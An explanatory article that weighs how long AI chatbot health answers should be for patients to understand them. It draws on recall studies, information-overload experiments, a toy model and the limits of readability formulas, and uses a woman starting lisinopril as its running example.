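# The best length for AI health answers, judged by what patients understand

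## The question and how it is measured

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT can answer the same health question at almost any length. A short answer may leave out something the patient needs. If the answer is long, the patient may stop reading before reaching that information, or may not remember it among so much else. Most research on this trade-off concerns printed documents, such as consent forms and medicine leaflets, and research on AI answers is newer and more limited.

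Suppose a woman has just been prescribed lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, and asks a chatbot what she should know before she starts. An 80-word answer can cover what the tablet does, when to take it and a warning or two. A 300-word answer can add the usual side effects, the medicines that interact with it and the signs that call for urgent care. A 900-word answer can also cover how the drug works, rare side effects, diet, alternatives and many qualifications. All three answers could be accurate, so the question is which one leaves her best able to take the tablet safely.

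Many people are in her position. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, according to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) by OpenAI, the company that makes it. In a US poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a similar share, 34%, from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. Between a fifth and a quarter of all adults gave reasons such as making sense of lab results or learning more about a doctor's diagnosis. These people often already had the information and used the chatbot because they had not understood it.

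AI answers to patients' health questions tend to be longer than doctors' answers. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions and physicians' replies, physicians averaged 62 words, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 227, OpenAI's GPT-4o 264 and its GPT-5 386. Newer models have since surpassed these, and their answers may differ in length. The benchmark doesn't show that 62 words is the best length for patients' understanding, because an AI judge scored the models' answers against the physicians' replies and nobody tested how well patients understood either.

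### Words, characters and minutes

Studies of printed documents usually measure length in words, while software counts characters. An English word averages about six characters, including the space after it, so 2,000 characters is about 330 words. Some benchmarks adjust a model's score for the length of its answers.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) is the best source on reading time and pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently reading English non-fiction averaged 238 words a minute, well under the 300 that textbooks had long given. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At the average speed, 2,000 characters take about 1.4 minutes to read.

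| Words | Characters, with spaces | At 175 words a minute | At 238 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 480 | 27 s | 20 s | 16 s |
| 300 | 1,800 | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 16 s | 1 min |
| 330 | 2,000 | 1 min 53 s | 1 min 23 s | 1 min 6 s |
| 900 | 5,400 | 5 min 9 s | 3 min 47 s | 3 min |

These times are probably too short for many patients. Older adults and people reading English as a second language read more slowly, and medical text has many long words, which slow all readers. The times also assume that the person reads the answer rather than scans it for something, which Brysbaert treats as a different activity. Apart from that distinction, he found no good evidence for an older theory that readers switch between several distinct speeds depending on their purpose.

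### What "best" could refer to

We could judge which answer is best for the woman with the new tablet by at least five outcomes. *Comprehension* is tested by whether she answers questions about the tablet correctly, or picks the right action when a tester describes a situation to her. *Recall* is what she can reproduce without the text. The other three are what she actually does at home, the anxiety the answer causes or relieves, and her satisfaction with it.

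Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, so there is plenty of data on it. In the Pew survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful and 5% rated it lower. But a reader who has misunderstood an answer can find it just as helpful as one who has understood it. Expert ratings, such as OpenAI's report that physicians rated its model's answers above those of other physicians, don't measure patients' understanding either.

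In interviews at Google, some people said they valued long health answers that they had only skimmed. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, watched people put their own health questions to prototype chatbots. In an earlier round, with shorter answers, participants more often read the whole answer. In a later round with 11 participants, one prototype tended to write long answers, and people more often reported scanning these for the relevant part. When asked about length, they still tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. They also missed the chatbot's clarifying questions. Only one of ten answered these directly, compared with all or nearly all in the earlier round, which Sayres and colleagues attribute largely to long answers that placed the questions inconsistently. The groups were tiny and the prototypes differed in more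 than length, so the interviews can't establish how often people praise text they have only skimmed.

What patients do is closer to what matters, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what they should have done. Gallup found that 14% of recent users of AI health information had skipped a visit to a provider because of it. In a KFF poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 48% followed the advice and 19% cross-checked it. These figures don't distinguish cases where skipping a visit is sensible, such as a cold, from cases where it is dangerous, such as a stroke.

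A bad outcome does not by itself show what went wrong when the patient read the answer. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet, consulted ChatGPT and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His physicians could not retrieve the conversation, so they could not check whether the answer contained a warning that he overlooked or no warning at all. The remedy would be a shorter or better ordered answer if he overlooked a warning, and a fuller one if there was none.

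An answer that improves comprehension can also increase anxiety. A complete list of rare side effects might raise the woman's score on a quiz about lisinopril but also frighten her out of taking it. Comprehension still has the strongest case for being the main measure. What she does at home depends on money, habit and her doctor as well as the text, so it is fairer to judge the text by what she understands, which a tester can measure within the hour. The test is most useful when it asks patients to choose an action as well as repeat facts.

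### How to test understanding

The same two answers could rank differently depending on whether the test is open-book, meaning that readers can look back at the text. In a closed-book test, every extra paragraph gives readers more to remember. In an open-book test, extra paragraphs give them more to search through, but a well-organised 900-word answer might do no harm.

Open-book and closed-book tests can both be realistic. A chatbot's answer usually stays in the chat history, so a patient who later wonders whether she may take ibuprofen can scroll back to it. But she has to know that there is something to look up. If her lips begin to swell, she needs to already know that this can be an emergency. Closed-book tests are closer to that situation, but they mix comprehension with memory, because a reader may understand a sentence and forget it ten minutes later.

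An *essential point* is a fact the patient must know to act safely. For a woman taking lisinopril, the essential points might be that she should take one tablet a day, keep taking it even when she feels well, stand up slowly because it can make her dizzy, ask before taking ibuprofen, ask before using a salt substitute that contains potassium, and get emergency help if her face, lips or tongue swell. An essential point missing from an answer is an *omission*.

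Testers need to fix such a list before anyone writes the answers. Suppose they do, and leave aside what readers knew already. Then the share of essential points a reader gets right is

score = c × u,

where c is the share of the points that the answer contains and u is the share of those that the reader takes in. Some invented numbers make the consequence plain. If the 80-word answer has four of the six points and readers take in 90% of what is there, they score 60%. If the 300-word answer has all six and readers take in 75%, they score 75%. If the 900-word answer also has all six but readers take in half, they score 50%. The middle answer wins.

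If testers write separate questions for each answer after seeing it, they will ask about only the four points in the 80-word answer. They then measure only u, and the shortest answer wins with 90% because its omissions aren't counted. If they instead draw one set of questions from the 900-word answer, including how the drug works and what the alternatives are, the short answer fails on facts that the patient may never need. In both cases, the choice of questions can decide which answer wins before any patient is tested.

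The best length always depends on someone's judgment of what the patient has to know, even when the list of essential points is fixed early. An 80-word answer cannot cover a pharmacist's list of 25 points, and a 900-word answer looks wasteful if the list has only three. Readers' prior knowledge also affects the results, since someone whose husband takes the same tablet may pass the test without reading the answer. Testers can allow for this by asking the same questions of a group that gets no text.

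### Length, difficulty and content

A writer can change an answer's length, reading difficulty or amount of content without changing the other two, though people often use "simpler" and "shorter" as if they meant the same thing. "Antihypertensive therapy may precipitate orthostatic hypotension" is six words long. "This tablet can make you dizzy when you stand up" is longer, at ten words, but makes much the same point and is far easier to read. Repeating the warning at the end of the answer would add length but no content.

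The distinction determines what an experiment can establish. If researchers cut a document by half, replace its jargon and drop its minor topics, and readers then do better, the result supports the whole revision but does not show which of the three changes caused the improvement.

In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) measured these qualities separately in real conversations. They analysed about 41,500 health chats from 1,558 US users of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, along with a similar number about finance. They measured length in words and difficulty with a standard readability formula based on word, sentence and syllable counts. As a rough stand-in for content, they used information density, the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to all other words. As signs of trouble, they looked for users repeating or rewording an earlier request, or asking for clarification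 because the answer had confused them.

In the health chats, longer answers were associated with slightly less repetition. The odds ratio was 0.997. If that ratio is per word, the odds of repetition were about a quarter lower for each extra 100 words. Neither readability nor information density was significantly related to repetition. In the finance chats, longer answers were associated with fewer requests for clarification when density was low and more when it was high, but this pattern was not significant in the health chats. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single feature has a fixed relationship with difficulty.

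That is a useful warning against rules of thumb, but follow-up questions are a poor substitute for a measure of what patients understand. A long answer may prevent a second question because it already answered it, or because it wore the reader out. A patient who has misunderstood her dose without noticing also has no reason to ask again.

Evidence from AI tutoring points the other way. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in the tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Yet concrete elaboration, which develops an idea with specifics, was associated with better understanding even after the analysis accounted for length. Reply lengths were not randomly assigned, and badly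 confused students may have received longer replies. Still, these results are what one would expect if useful content helps understanding and length itself hurts it. Testing that would require an experiment that varies the two separately.

### Who is reading

*Health literacy* is the ability to find, understand and use health information. It concerns a single subject but requires more skills than general literacy does. Still, someone who struggles with reading in general will struggle with a written health answer.

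The largest recent measure of general literacy comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries, according to Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, which the OECD published in 2024, reports that on average 26% of adults scored at or below Level 1 on a scale that runs up to Level 5. The average US score was about the same as the OECD average.

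The 17% of adults at Level 1 can handle short texts, typically a single page of up to a few hundred words with little or no distracting information. The 9% below Level 1 can handle sentences or short, simple paragraphs. People need to be at Level 2 to manage longer texts with some distracting information. These descriptions suggest that a Level 1 reader can handle the 300-word answer about lisinopril if it sticks to the point, but probably not the 900-word answer. However, the descriptions cover the difficulty of whole tasks, so "a few hundred words" is not a cut-off, and the same reader might not understand a 200-word answer with many qualifications.

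Literacy fell in 11 countries and economies, held steady in 14 and rose in two between the survey's two rounds, which were roughly a decade apart, according to the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*.

It is uncertain how well these figures describe the people who ask chatbots about their health. Kikuchi and colleagues found such use more common among adults under 50, college graduates and people with higher incomes, who on average read better than the general population. But DeVerna and colleagues count people with limited health literacy or no reliable access to care among those most exposed to AI health guidance. The OECD survey also leaves out people over 65, who make up a large share of those taking blood-pressure tablets, and respondents aged 55 to 65 already scored lower than younger adults.

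## Why adding information can lower understanding

Adding a point to a health answer leaves the essential points in place, so if the reader understands less, it is because she takes in a smaller share of the answer. Psychologists have measured such losses since the 1960s, mostly by counting how much patients remember of what a doctor told them. Reading may strain memory less than listening, because the reader sets the pace and can look back.

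### What people remember from short and long lists

McDonald, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *Recalling and Intending to Enact Health Recommendations*, showed 193 online workers between 2 and 20 written health recommendations, drawn at random from a pool of 23. Each was about 34 words long and gave an instruction, such as to quit smoking, followed by a sentence or two on why it helps. The lists ranged from under 70 words to about 670. Participants read for as long as they liked, then typed what they remembered. "Quit smoking" counted as correct, but "about smoking" did not, because it left out what to do.

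For every three recommendations the researchers added, readers remembered about one more and forgot about two more. With 14 or more on the list, they recalled about seven. The share recalled fell by 1.6 percentage points with each addition. In a second experiment, with 266 workers and lists of 2 to 12, it fell by 4.9 points. The researchers also asked these readers which recommendations they planned to follow. At the rate the researchers found, a list would need about 17 more recommendations for readers to plan to follow one more.

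A longer list can leave readers knowing more in total but less likely to know any particular item. McDonald and colleagues conclude that long lists suit advice whose items are interchangeable, such as ways to eat more vegetables, and short lists suit advice that people need to follow as a complete set. The warnings about lisinopril aren't interchangeable, because a woman who remembers seven facts about her tablet is no safer if she forgets the warning about swelling of the face and lips.

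Philip Ley was one of the first psychologists to study patients' memory of what doctors said aloud. According to *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication*, this early research found that 81.8% of patients given two statements remembered everything, compared with 3.0% of those given seven or more.

Part of that drop occurs because a perfect score is harder to get on a longer list. If each statement had the same independent chance of being remembered, 81.8% for two statements would imply about 90% for each, and half of patients would still remember all seven. The share would fall to 3% only with about 35 statements. So patients who heard more probably also remembered each statement less well, unless those with long lists differed in some other way, such as being sicker.

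Later writers often repeat that patients immediately forget 40–80% of what medical staff tell them, a range that Roy Kessels gave in a 2003 review. It is too wide to be much use, and results vary a great deal with the setting:

- *Visits to a GP.* *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* did not bear out the 40–80% range. Still, a doctor who gave four instructions could be almost certain that the patient would not recall one or two of them. The researchers had excluded patients with more than one problem.
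- *Discharge talks.* In the trial behind *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, patients immediately recalled 10.3 of the physicians' utterances on average, or 27.8%. That implies that they had heard roughly 37.
- *Conversations with health care providers.* AARP (2018), the US organisation for older people, describes a Brown University study in which patients forgot or never learned about half of the essential information. Prompting brought back another 36%. Patients who had not finished high school recalled 38% of the decisions and recommendations, against 65% for college graduates.

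The Brown patients still remembered much of what they seemed to have forgotten, but they needed a cue to recall it. A saved chatbot answer can serve as that cue.

### How the loss happens

The usual explanation starts with *working memory*, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. George Miller's 1956 paper put its limit at seven items, plus or minus two. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality draws on that limit in its advice on reporting the quality of care, *Why Does the Presentation of Health Care Quality Scores Matter?* Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, cite a lower limit of four to six for the features people can weigh when choosing between options.

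Neither number sets a maximum for how many facts a text can include, because people read a few ideas at a time and store some of them as they go. Patients in the discharge trial, for example, recalled ten utterances. These limits matter most when readers have to keep several facts in mind at once, such as when they compare three treatments or work through a warning with two exceptions.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that readers store a few recommendations separately in memory but merge a long list into a general category. Advice on fat, vegetables, sugar, smoking and walking, for example, becomes "healthy lifestyle". When readers later try to recall the list, the category reminds them of the items that fit it best, and they forget the rest. A patient who has read twelve warnings about lisinopril might likewise remember only that "it has some side effects" and not know what to do if her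 tongue swells.

Some facts never reach memory because the reader skips them, as people did when they scanned long answers in the Google interviews. *Is there such a thing as too much information?* (Rozenblit, 2016) describes an experiment in which people used online information to choose a hospital for knee surgery. They reported more confusion when there was a lot of information, and the more confused they were, the faster they narrowed their options. Rozenblit adds that confused people tend to look for whatever confirms what they already believe. If so, long answers are riskiest for readers who start with a mistaken idea, because they most need to notice the sentence that corrects it.

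Skipping probably explains only part of the drop. In their second experiment, McDonald and colleagues put each recommendation on its own page, which makes it harder to skim past one, and the share recalled still fell.

### When minor facts compete with important ones

In a 2007 paper with "Less is more" in its title, the psychologist Ellen Peters and her colleagues asked whether harmless extra facts get in the way of the ones that matter. In three experiments, 303 working-age adults, chosen to span levels of education, compared hospitals (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2006, an earlier conference summary of the work).

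In one experiment, a group saw only the cost of each hospital and four signs of its quality, such as how often it followed guidelines for treating heart attacks. Two other groups saw the same five facts plus four less relevant ones, including the number of beds and the quality of the food. Rozenblit reports the results:

| What people saw | Chose the highest-quality hospital |
|---|---|
| Five facts on cost and quality | 62% |
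| Nine facts, with quality first and highlighted | 48% |
| Nine facts, in no special order | 40% |

The group with five facts also answered the most comprehension questions correctly, although nobody had hidden anything from the other groups or told them anything false. Highlighting recovered only 8 of the 22 percentage points lost to the extra facts, so putting the important material first was at best a partial remedy. Across the three experiments, simpler presentation helped people with weak number skills the most.

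Removing irrelevant options can also improve understanding. *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act* (Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins, 2014) describes a test of an online tool for women with breast cancer. The tool normally showed the outlook with no further treatment, hormonal therapy, chemotherapy, or the two combined. Only two of these options made sense for most women, and women who saw just those two learned significantly more.

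A larger Dutch experiment found that adding information had almost no effect on understanding. Zwijnenberg and colleagues showed 414 people 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about each of three hospitals that offered hip and knee surgery. All five comprehension questions concerned the three facts that every group saw, so people who saw the shortest version were not at a disadvantage. Average scores out of five were 4.0, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.1, from the shortest version to the longest. At least 97% of each group picked the best hospital.

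After adjusting for age, education and skills, Zwijnenberg and colleagues found that people given seven facts understood slightly less than people given three, though they rated the information as more useful. But groups given 11 and 15 facts did not score significantly below the group given three, which would be unexpected if each added fact made understanding worse. Age, literacy and education were more strongly related to comprehension than the number of facts was.

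Several differences could explain the conflict. The Dutch participants answered with the table in front of them, and they were good readers: 88% got every literacy question right. Their choice was also easy, because one hospital matched or beat the others on everything. According to Zwijnenberg and colleagues, the best hospital in the Peters experiment was also the most expensive, so people had to weigh quality against cost. Extra facts seem to do little harm when a capable reader only needs to look something up, but more harm when the reader has to combine facts into a decision.

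### The order of the points

Ley found that patients best remember what a doctor tells them first and what they consider important. Instructions are often harder to remember because doctors tend to give them late, after the diagnosis and the explanation, and patients tend to think them less important. An answer that opens with how lisinopril relaxes the blood vessels and ends with when to call an ambulance has the same problem, and each paragraph added in between makes it worse by pushing the instruction later.

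Reordering a text can improve recall without any cuts. In *Using Text Structure to Improve Older Adults' Recall of Important Medical Information*, 70 people over 65 read passages about high blood pressure and arthritis. Physicians had picked out the key ideas beforehand. Half of the readers got versions that presented those ideas as main points rather than as details under other headings, and they recalled more of the key ideas than the other half did.

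Layout also affects understanding, even when the facts stay the same. *Risk communication in tables versus text* compared the same medical information in prose and in a simple table. Readers of the table scored 0.39 of a standard deviation higher on comprehension, a large gain for a change of format. Six weeks later, the difference in recall was small (29.8% against 27.7%). A good layout apparently helps people find and use facts far more than remember them.

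### What a longer answer can add

The best argument for a longer answer is that the writer doesn't know which fact the reader needs. Lisinopril, for example, can harm a fetus. A woman who hopes to become pregnant needs that warning and a woman of 70 doesn't, but it may not be clear from one short question to a chatbot which of them is asking. The warning gives the older woman an extra sentence to read, but without it the younger woman may not learn of the risk in time.

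Background can also help a patient understand an instruction. "Ask before using a salt substitute" sounds arbitrary on its own. If the answer adds that lisinopril can raise potassium and that many salt substitutes contain potassium, the patient has a reason to remember the advice and can work out that potassium supplements need the same care. The recommendations in the McDonald experiments all came with reasons, so we can't tell from those results whether leaving the reasons out would have helped or hurt.

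The evidence on numbers is better. In an experiment by Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins, some people saw figures for how likely a medicine's side effects were, and others saw only words. Those who saw figures were less likely to overestimate the risks and more willing to take the medicine. This was also true of people with weak number skills, for whom a writer might cut the numbers to make an answer simpler.

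An added fact can mislead. Peters, in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* (2008), describes a study in which people gave a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 an average rating of 9.4 out of 20. Another group gave an average of 14.9 to a strictly worse version, in which they also lost five cents if they didn't win. The small loss gave people something to compare $9 with, which made $9 look better. A health answer could similarly distort how patients judge a drug's common side effect by setting it beside a trivial one.

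Tarn and Flocke (2011) note in *New prescriptions* that patients who receive more information about a new medicine follow the treatment better and have better results. The information may not be the cause, however, because doctors may explain more to patients who are already keen to take the medicine.

Asking patients how much information they want isn't enough to determine how long an answer should be. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett observe in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care* that people can use only a limited number of facts in a decision but often ask for more. People interviewed for *How do healthcare consumers process and evaluate comparative healthcare information?* felt overwhelmed by hospital data and misunderstood a lot of it, yet they called nearly all of it important and in some cases wanted more detail.

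### A toy model of inclusion and retention

A small model shows how these two pressures can produce a best length. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the reader needs one particular point, that the writer doesn't know which, and that the answer contains n points. The chance that she ends up knowing what she needs is

P(n) = (1 − 0.7^n) × e^(−0.1n).

The first factor is the chance that the answer includes the point she needs. Each point the writer adds has a 30% chance of being that point, if none of the earlier ones was. The second factor is the chance that she retains the point if the answer includes it. Each added point cuts that chance by about a tenth. The last column of the table replaces 0.7 with 0.5 to represent a chatbot that can guess better because it first asked a clarifying question.

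| Points | Included | Retained | Both | Both, after a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Without the question, patients understand the most from an answer with four points, though three or five do almost as well. Going from four points down to two lowers understanding about as much as going up to eight, so a writer who is unsure of the right length is safer choosing the longer answer.

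A rater who forgets nothing judges an answer only by the "Included" column. That number rises with every added point, so this rater prefers eight points to four, and would prefer twenty to eight, even though the patient becomes less likely to understand the answer.

Asking the clarifying question helps more than any change in the answer's length. Assuming the patient responds, it shortens the best answer from four points to three and raises the chance of success from 0.51 to 0.65.

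For other values, write q for the chance that an added point misses and k for the rate at which length erodes retention. Another point is worth adding as long as it raises the first factor by a larger proportion than it lowers the second. The two balance when

q^n = k / (k + ln(1/q)),

which gives n = 4.3 for the numbers above. Only losses that grow with length affect this result. If the reader forgets half of everything by next week, however long the answer was, her chances halve but the best length stays the same.

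The weakest assumption is the rate of loss, k. If k is 0.1, the number of points a reader remembers should peak at 3.7 when the page has ten points, then decline as more are added. McDonald and colleagues saw no decline, and their readers remembered about seven of 14 points. A k of 0.05 fits that result, and the best answer then has six points, with a 0.65 chance of success. But those readers took the test immediately and had nothing else to worry about. If patients can look back at the text and know when to do so, k may be close to zero, as the Dutch results suggest. In that case the model has no best length, because adding points always helps.

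The model also assumes that the reader needs only one point. The woman with the new tablet needs six, so a four-point answer will leave out two of them. The model treats every failure as equally bad, although forgetting to stand up slowly is much less serious than ignoring a swollen tongue. It also assumes that each added point makes the others harder to remember. If an explanation of potassium makes the warning about salt substitutes easier to remember, adding it can raise both factors.

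## Readability formulas and what they leave out

Guidance on writing for patients often sets a maximum *reading grade*, usually the US sixth or eighth grade. A *readability formula* calculates this grade from surface features of a text, such as word and sentence length. The calculation is quick and needs no patients, so researchers often use it to judge whether a chatbot's health answers are simple enough. But the grade doesn't depend on how long an answer is or what it says, and removing something the patient needs can lower the grade.

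### Three common formulas

Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, introduced the Reading Ease score:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Scores run from about 0 to 100, and higher scores mean easier text. Flesch's guide *How to Write Plain English* sets 60 as the minimum for plain English, recommends at least 80 for conversational writing aimed at consumers, and lists an average of 92 for comics.

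The US Navy wanted a formula that suited its own manuals and gave a school grade directly. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test. Each person then read nine of 18 passages from training manuals, with every fifth word missing, and tried to fill in the blanks. The researchers set a passage's difficulty at the reading grade where half of the readers got at least 35% of the blanks right. The equation that best predicted this difficulty is now called the Flesch–Kincaid grade:

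Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The third formula, SMOG, is simple enough to work out by hand. McLaughlin (1969), in *SMOG Grading*, tells users to take 30 sentences, ten each from the beginning, middle and end of a text, and count the words with three or more syllables. Then

Grade = 3 + √(number of long words).

In an example from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 26 long words in 30 sentences give a reading grade of 8.1. A 300-word health answer usually has fewer than 30 sentences, so anyone scoring it must scale up the number of long words.

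McLaughlin fitted SMOG to 390 school test passages, using the average reading grade of pupils who answered every question on a passage correctly. This is a stricter standard than filling in 35% of a passage's missing words, and SMOG grades tend to be higher than those from formulas with less strict standards. The same text may therefore score at a sixth-grade level on one formula and an eighth-grade level on another.

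### What does not affect the grade

Suppose that two texts have 100 words each. Text A has five sentences and 170 syllables. Text B has ten sentences and 140 syllables.

| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Reading Ease | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 words | 20 | 1.7 | 42.7 | 12.3 |
| B, 100 words | 10 | 1.4 | 78.2 | 4.8 |
| B printed twice, 200 words | 10 | 1.4 | 78.2 | 4.8 |
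| B printed nine times, 900 words | 10 | 1.4 | 78.2 | 4.8 |

For text A, the grade is 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.7 − 15.59 = 12.3. Text B scores more than seven grades lower, with about half the difference due to shorter sentences and half to shorter words. Printing text B twice doesn't change its grade, because the formula uses only averages. A 900-word answer about lisinopril can therefore have the same grade as an 80-word answer, although it takes about 11 times as long to read.

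The order of the sentences doesn't change the grade either. A warning about a swollen tongue affects the grade equally whether it opens the answer or comes after six paragraphs on how the drug works. The formulas also don't measure whether a sentence is relevant or true. "Take one tablet a day" and "Take nine tablets a day" get the same grade because they have the same number of words and syllables, even though the second describes an overdose.

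### How well grades predict comprehension

Reading grades roughly predict which texts people will find hard, but the grade for an individual text can be wrong by several levels. In the Navy data, two formulas closely related to Flesch–Kincaid accounted for a little over half of the variation in difficulty between passages. Across the 18 passages, the new Flesch–Kincaid grade missed the tested difficulty by an average of 2.1 grades, even though the researchers had fitted the equation to those passages. A passage on when to salute tested at grade 5.8, but the formula gave it 9.3. Another on how rope is made tested at 16.1, but the formula gave it 11.8.

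SMOG has a similar margin of error. McLaughlin himself estimated that its grade is off by more than 1.5 about a third of the time. He also had 64 university students read eight magazine and journal passages of 1,000 words each and recall everything they could. The more long words a passage had, the fewer main ideas students recalled per minute of reading, with no exceptions among the eight. But the result covers only eight passages, and the measure combines how much students remembered with how fast they read.

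None of this shows that rewriting a text to get a better grade makes it easier to understand. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested that directly on US Navy recruits. They took eight passages from a standard reading test and wrote three new versions of each, one with simpler words, one with simpler sentences and one with both. Following common advice on plain writing, they replaced about a quarter of the content words with more familiar ones and cut the average sentence from 21 words to 10. Together, the changes lowered the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 11.5 to 5.5.

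| How recruits were tested | Recruits | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the questions before reading, then answered them afterwards | 230 | Simpler words raised scores from 60.0% to 63.3% |
| Against the clock, with the passage in front of them | 571 | Simpler words raised weak readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7% |
| Filled in missing words, with no time limit | 124 | Making both changes raised scores by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant |
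| Closed-book, without seeing the questions first | 244 | Simpler words raised weak readers' scores by about 13 points but barely helped strong readers |

Lowering the reading level by six grades had almost no practical effect in three of the four tests. The fourth test relied on memory, which matters for health answers because a patient whose tongue starts to swell is also relying on memory. But even in that test, grade level was a poor guide to the benefit. Weak readers did best with the version that had simpler words and the original long sentences, at grade 10.1, and less well with the version at grade 5.5. Duffy and U'Ren had also simplified the questions to match the passages, so part of the gain may have come from easier questions.

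In a fifth analysis, Duffy and U'Ren found that the questions were sensitive enough to detect differences in difficulty. Among the original passages, readers tended to answer more questions correctly on those with lower reading grades, with correlations of −0.70 and −0.57 in the two experiments they checked. Their explanation is that a conscientious writer uses simple words and sentences but also organises the material well and gives examples. Short sentences are then a sign of a clear text but not the main reason it is clear, and an editor who only shortens the sentences doesn't improve the organisation or add examples. This would also help explain why trials of consent forms can find different comprehension at similar reading grades.

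Earlier experiments had mostly found the same thing. Duffy and U'Ren cite a 1963 review by the readability researcher George Klare, which found only six controlled studies of simpler words or sentences, of which one had a positive result. In a later study, researchers taught readers the difficult words in a text beforehand. The readers' knowledge of those words improved by 20%, but their comprehension of the text did not improve.

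Klare reasonably argued that simplification fails in experiments when readers are highly motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time, because they can work through a difficult text anyway. Duffy and U'Ren designed their experiments with this in mind, using unfamiliar topics, unmotivated recruits and, in one test, a severe time limit, so his argument doesn't easily explain their results. But the results may not apply to patients reading about their own medicine, because the recruits were young men reading general passages from a reading test, and patients may meet many more words that they don't know at all.

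### When a formula is useful

The best argument for readability formulas is that testing readers on every text is impractical. In the 1970s the Navy had an estimated 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 a year. It could not test readers on every page, and expert judges disagreed about which texts were easy to understand. A chatbot company has the same problem on a much larger scale. Applying the SMOG formula by hand took McLaughlin about nine minutes. Software can now score thousands of answers in seconds, and the scores are repeatable if the software and settings don't change.

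Formulas are also good at detecting very hard text. "Antihypertensive therapy may precipitate orthostatic hypotension" has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 30, far beyond any year of school. "This tablet can make you dizzy when you stand up" has a grade of 2.5. Duffy and U'Ren accept that a formula can be an effective guide when many of the words are unfamiliar to the reader, the sentences are extremely complex and the task is more than looking something up, as long as the writer doesn't write just to satisfy the formula. It therefore makes sense to revise an answer with a very high grade, but a low grade is only weak evidence that patients will understand it.

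### Reading grades of AI answers

Most health answers that researchers have collected from chatbots score well above the recommended grade levels. Whittaker and Sun (2025), in *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions*, combined 42 studies with 86 tests of chatbots. The answers scored below college level in only ten tests, and never as low as sixth grade. A larger review, *Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts Using Classical Linguistic Indices* (2026), covered 140 studies of 21 chatbots. Most answers were at a secondary-school or early-college level, above the review's eighth-grade standard. Answers about cancer were among the hardest to read. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models gave the easiest answers, close to the recommended level.

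These reviews mainly describe ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which newer models have replaced. The grades also depend on how people phrased the question. Whittaker and Sun put six questions from the earlier studies to GPT-4o, first unchanged and then with a request for a sixth-grade reading level. The average Reading Ease score rose from 28 to 75. Most of the simplified answers scored at a seventh-grade level, so adding one sentence to the question removed most of the reading difficulty that the formulas measure.

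The same review found that answers rated higher for quality on DISCERN, a 16-question checklist for written information about treatments, were harder to read. This is only weak evidence that good content has to be difficult. Quality accounted for only about 6% of the variation in Reading Ease, and the link disappeared when Whittaker and Sun looked at ChatGPT-4 alone or used the Flesch–Kincaid grade instead of Reading Ease. Whittaker and Sun also point out that raters may give higher marks to technical detail. If so, the link reflects clinicians' tastes as much as patients' needs.

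Formatting is another source of error. Chatbots often use bullet points, and software can count a list without full stops as one long sentence. Whittaker and Sun report that online calculators can differ by as much as ten Reading Ease points on the same text. If the whole difference comes from how they count sentences, ten points equals almost ten words per sentence, or 3.8 Flesch–Kincaid grades, which is more than enough to move an answer from the eighth grade to high school level.

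### How a better grade can hide an omission

This 48-word answer covers all six essential points for the woman taking lisinopril:

> Take one tablet a day. Keep taking it even when you feel well. Stand up slowly, because the tablet can make you dizzy. Ask your pharmacist before you take ibuprofen or use a salt substitute that contains potassium. Get emergency help if your face, lips or tongue swell.
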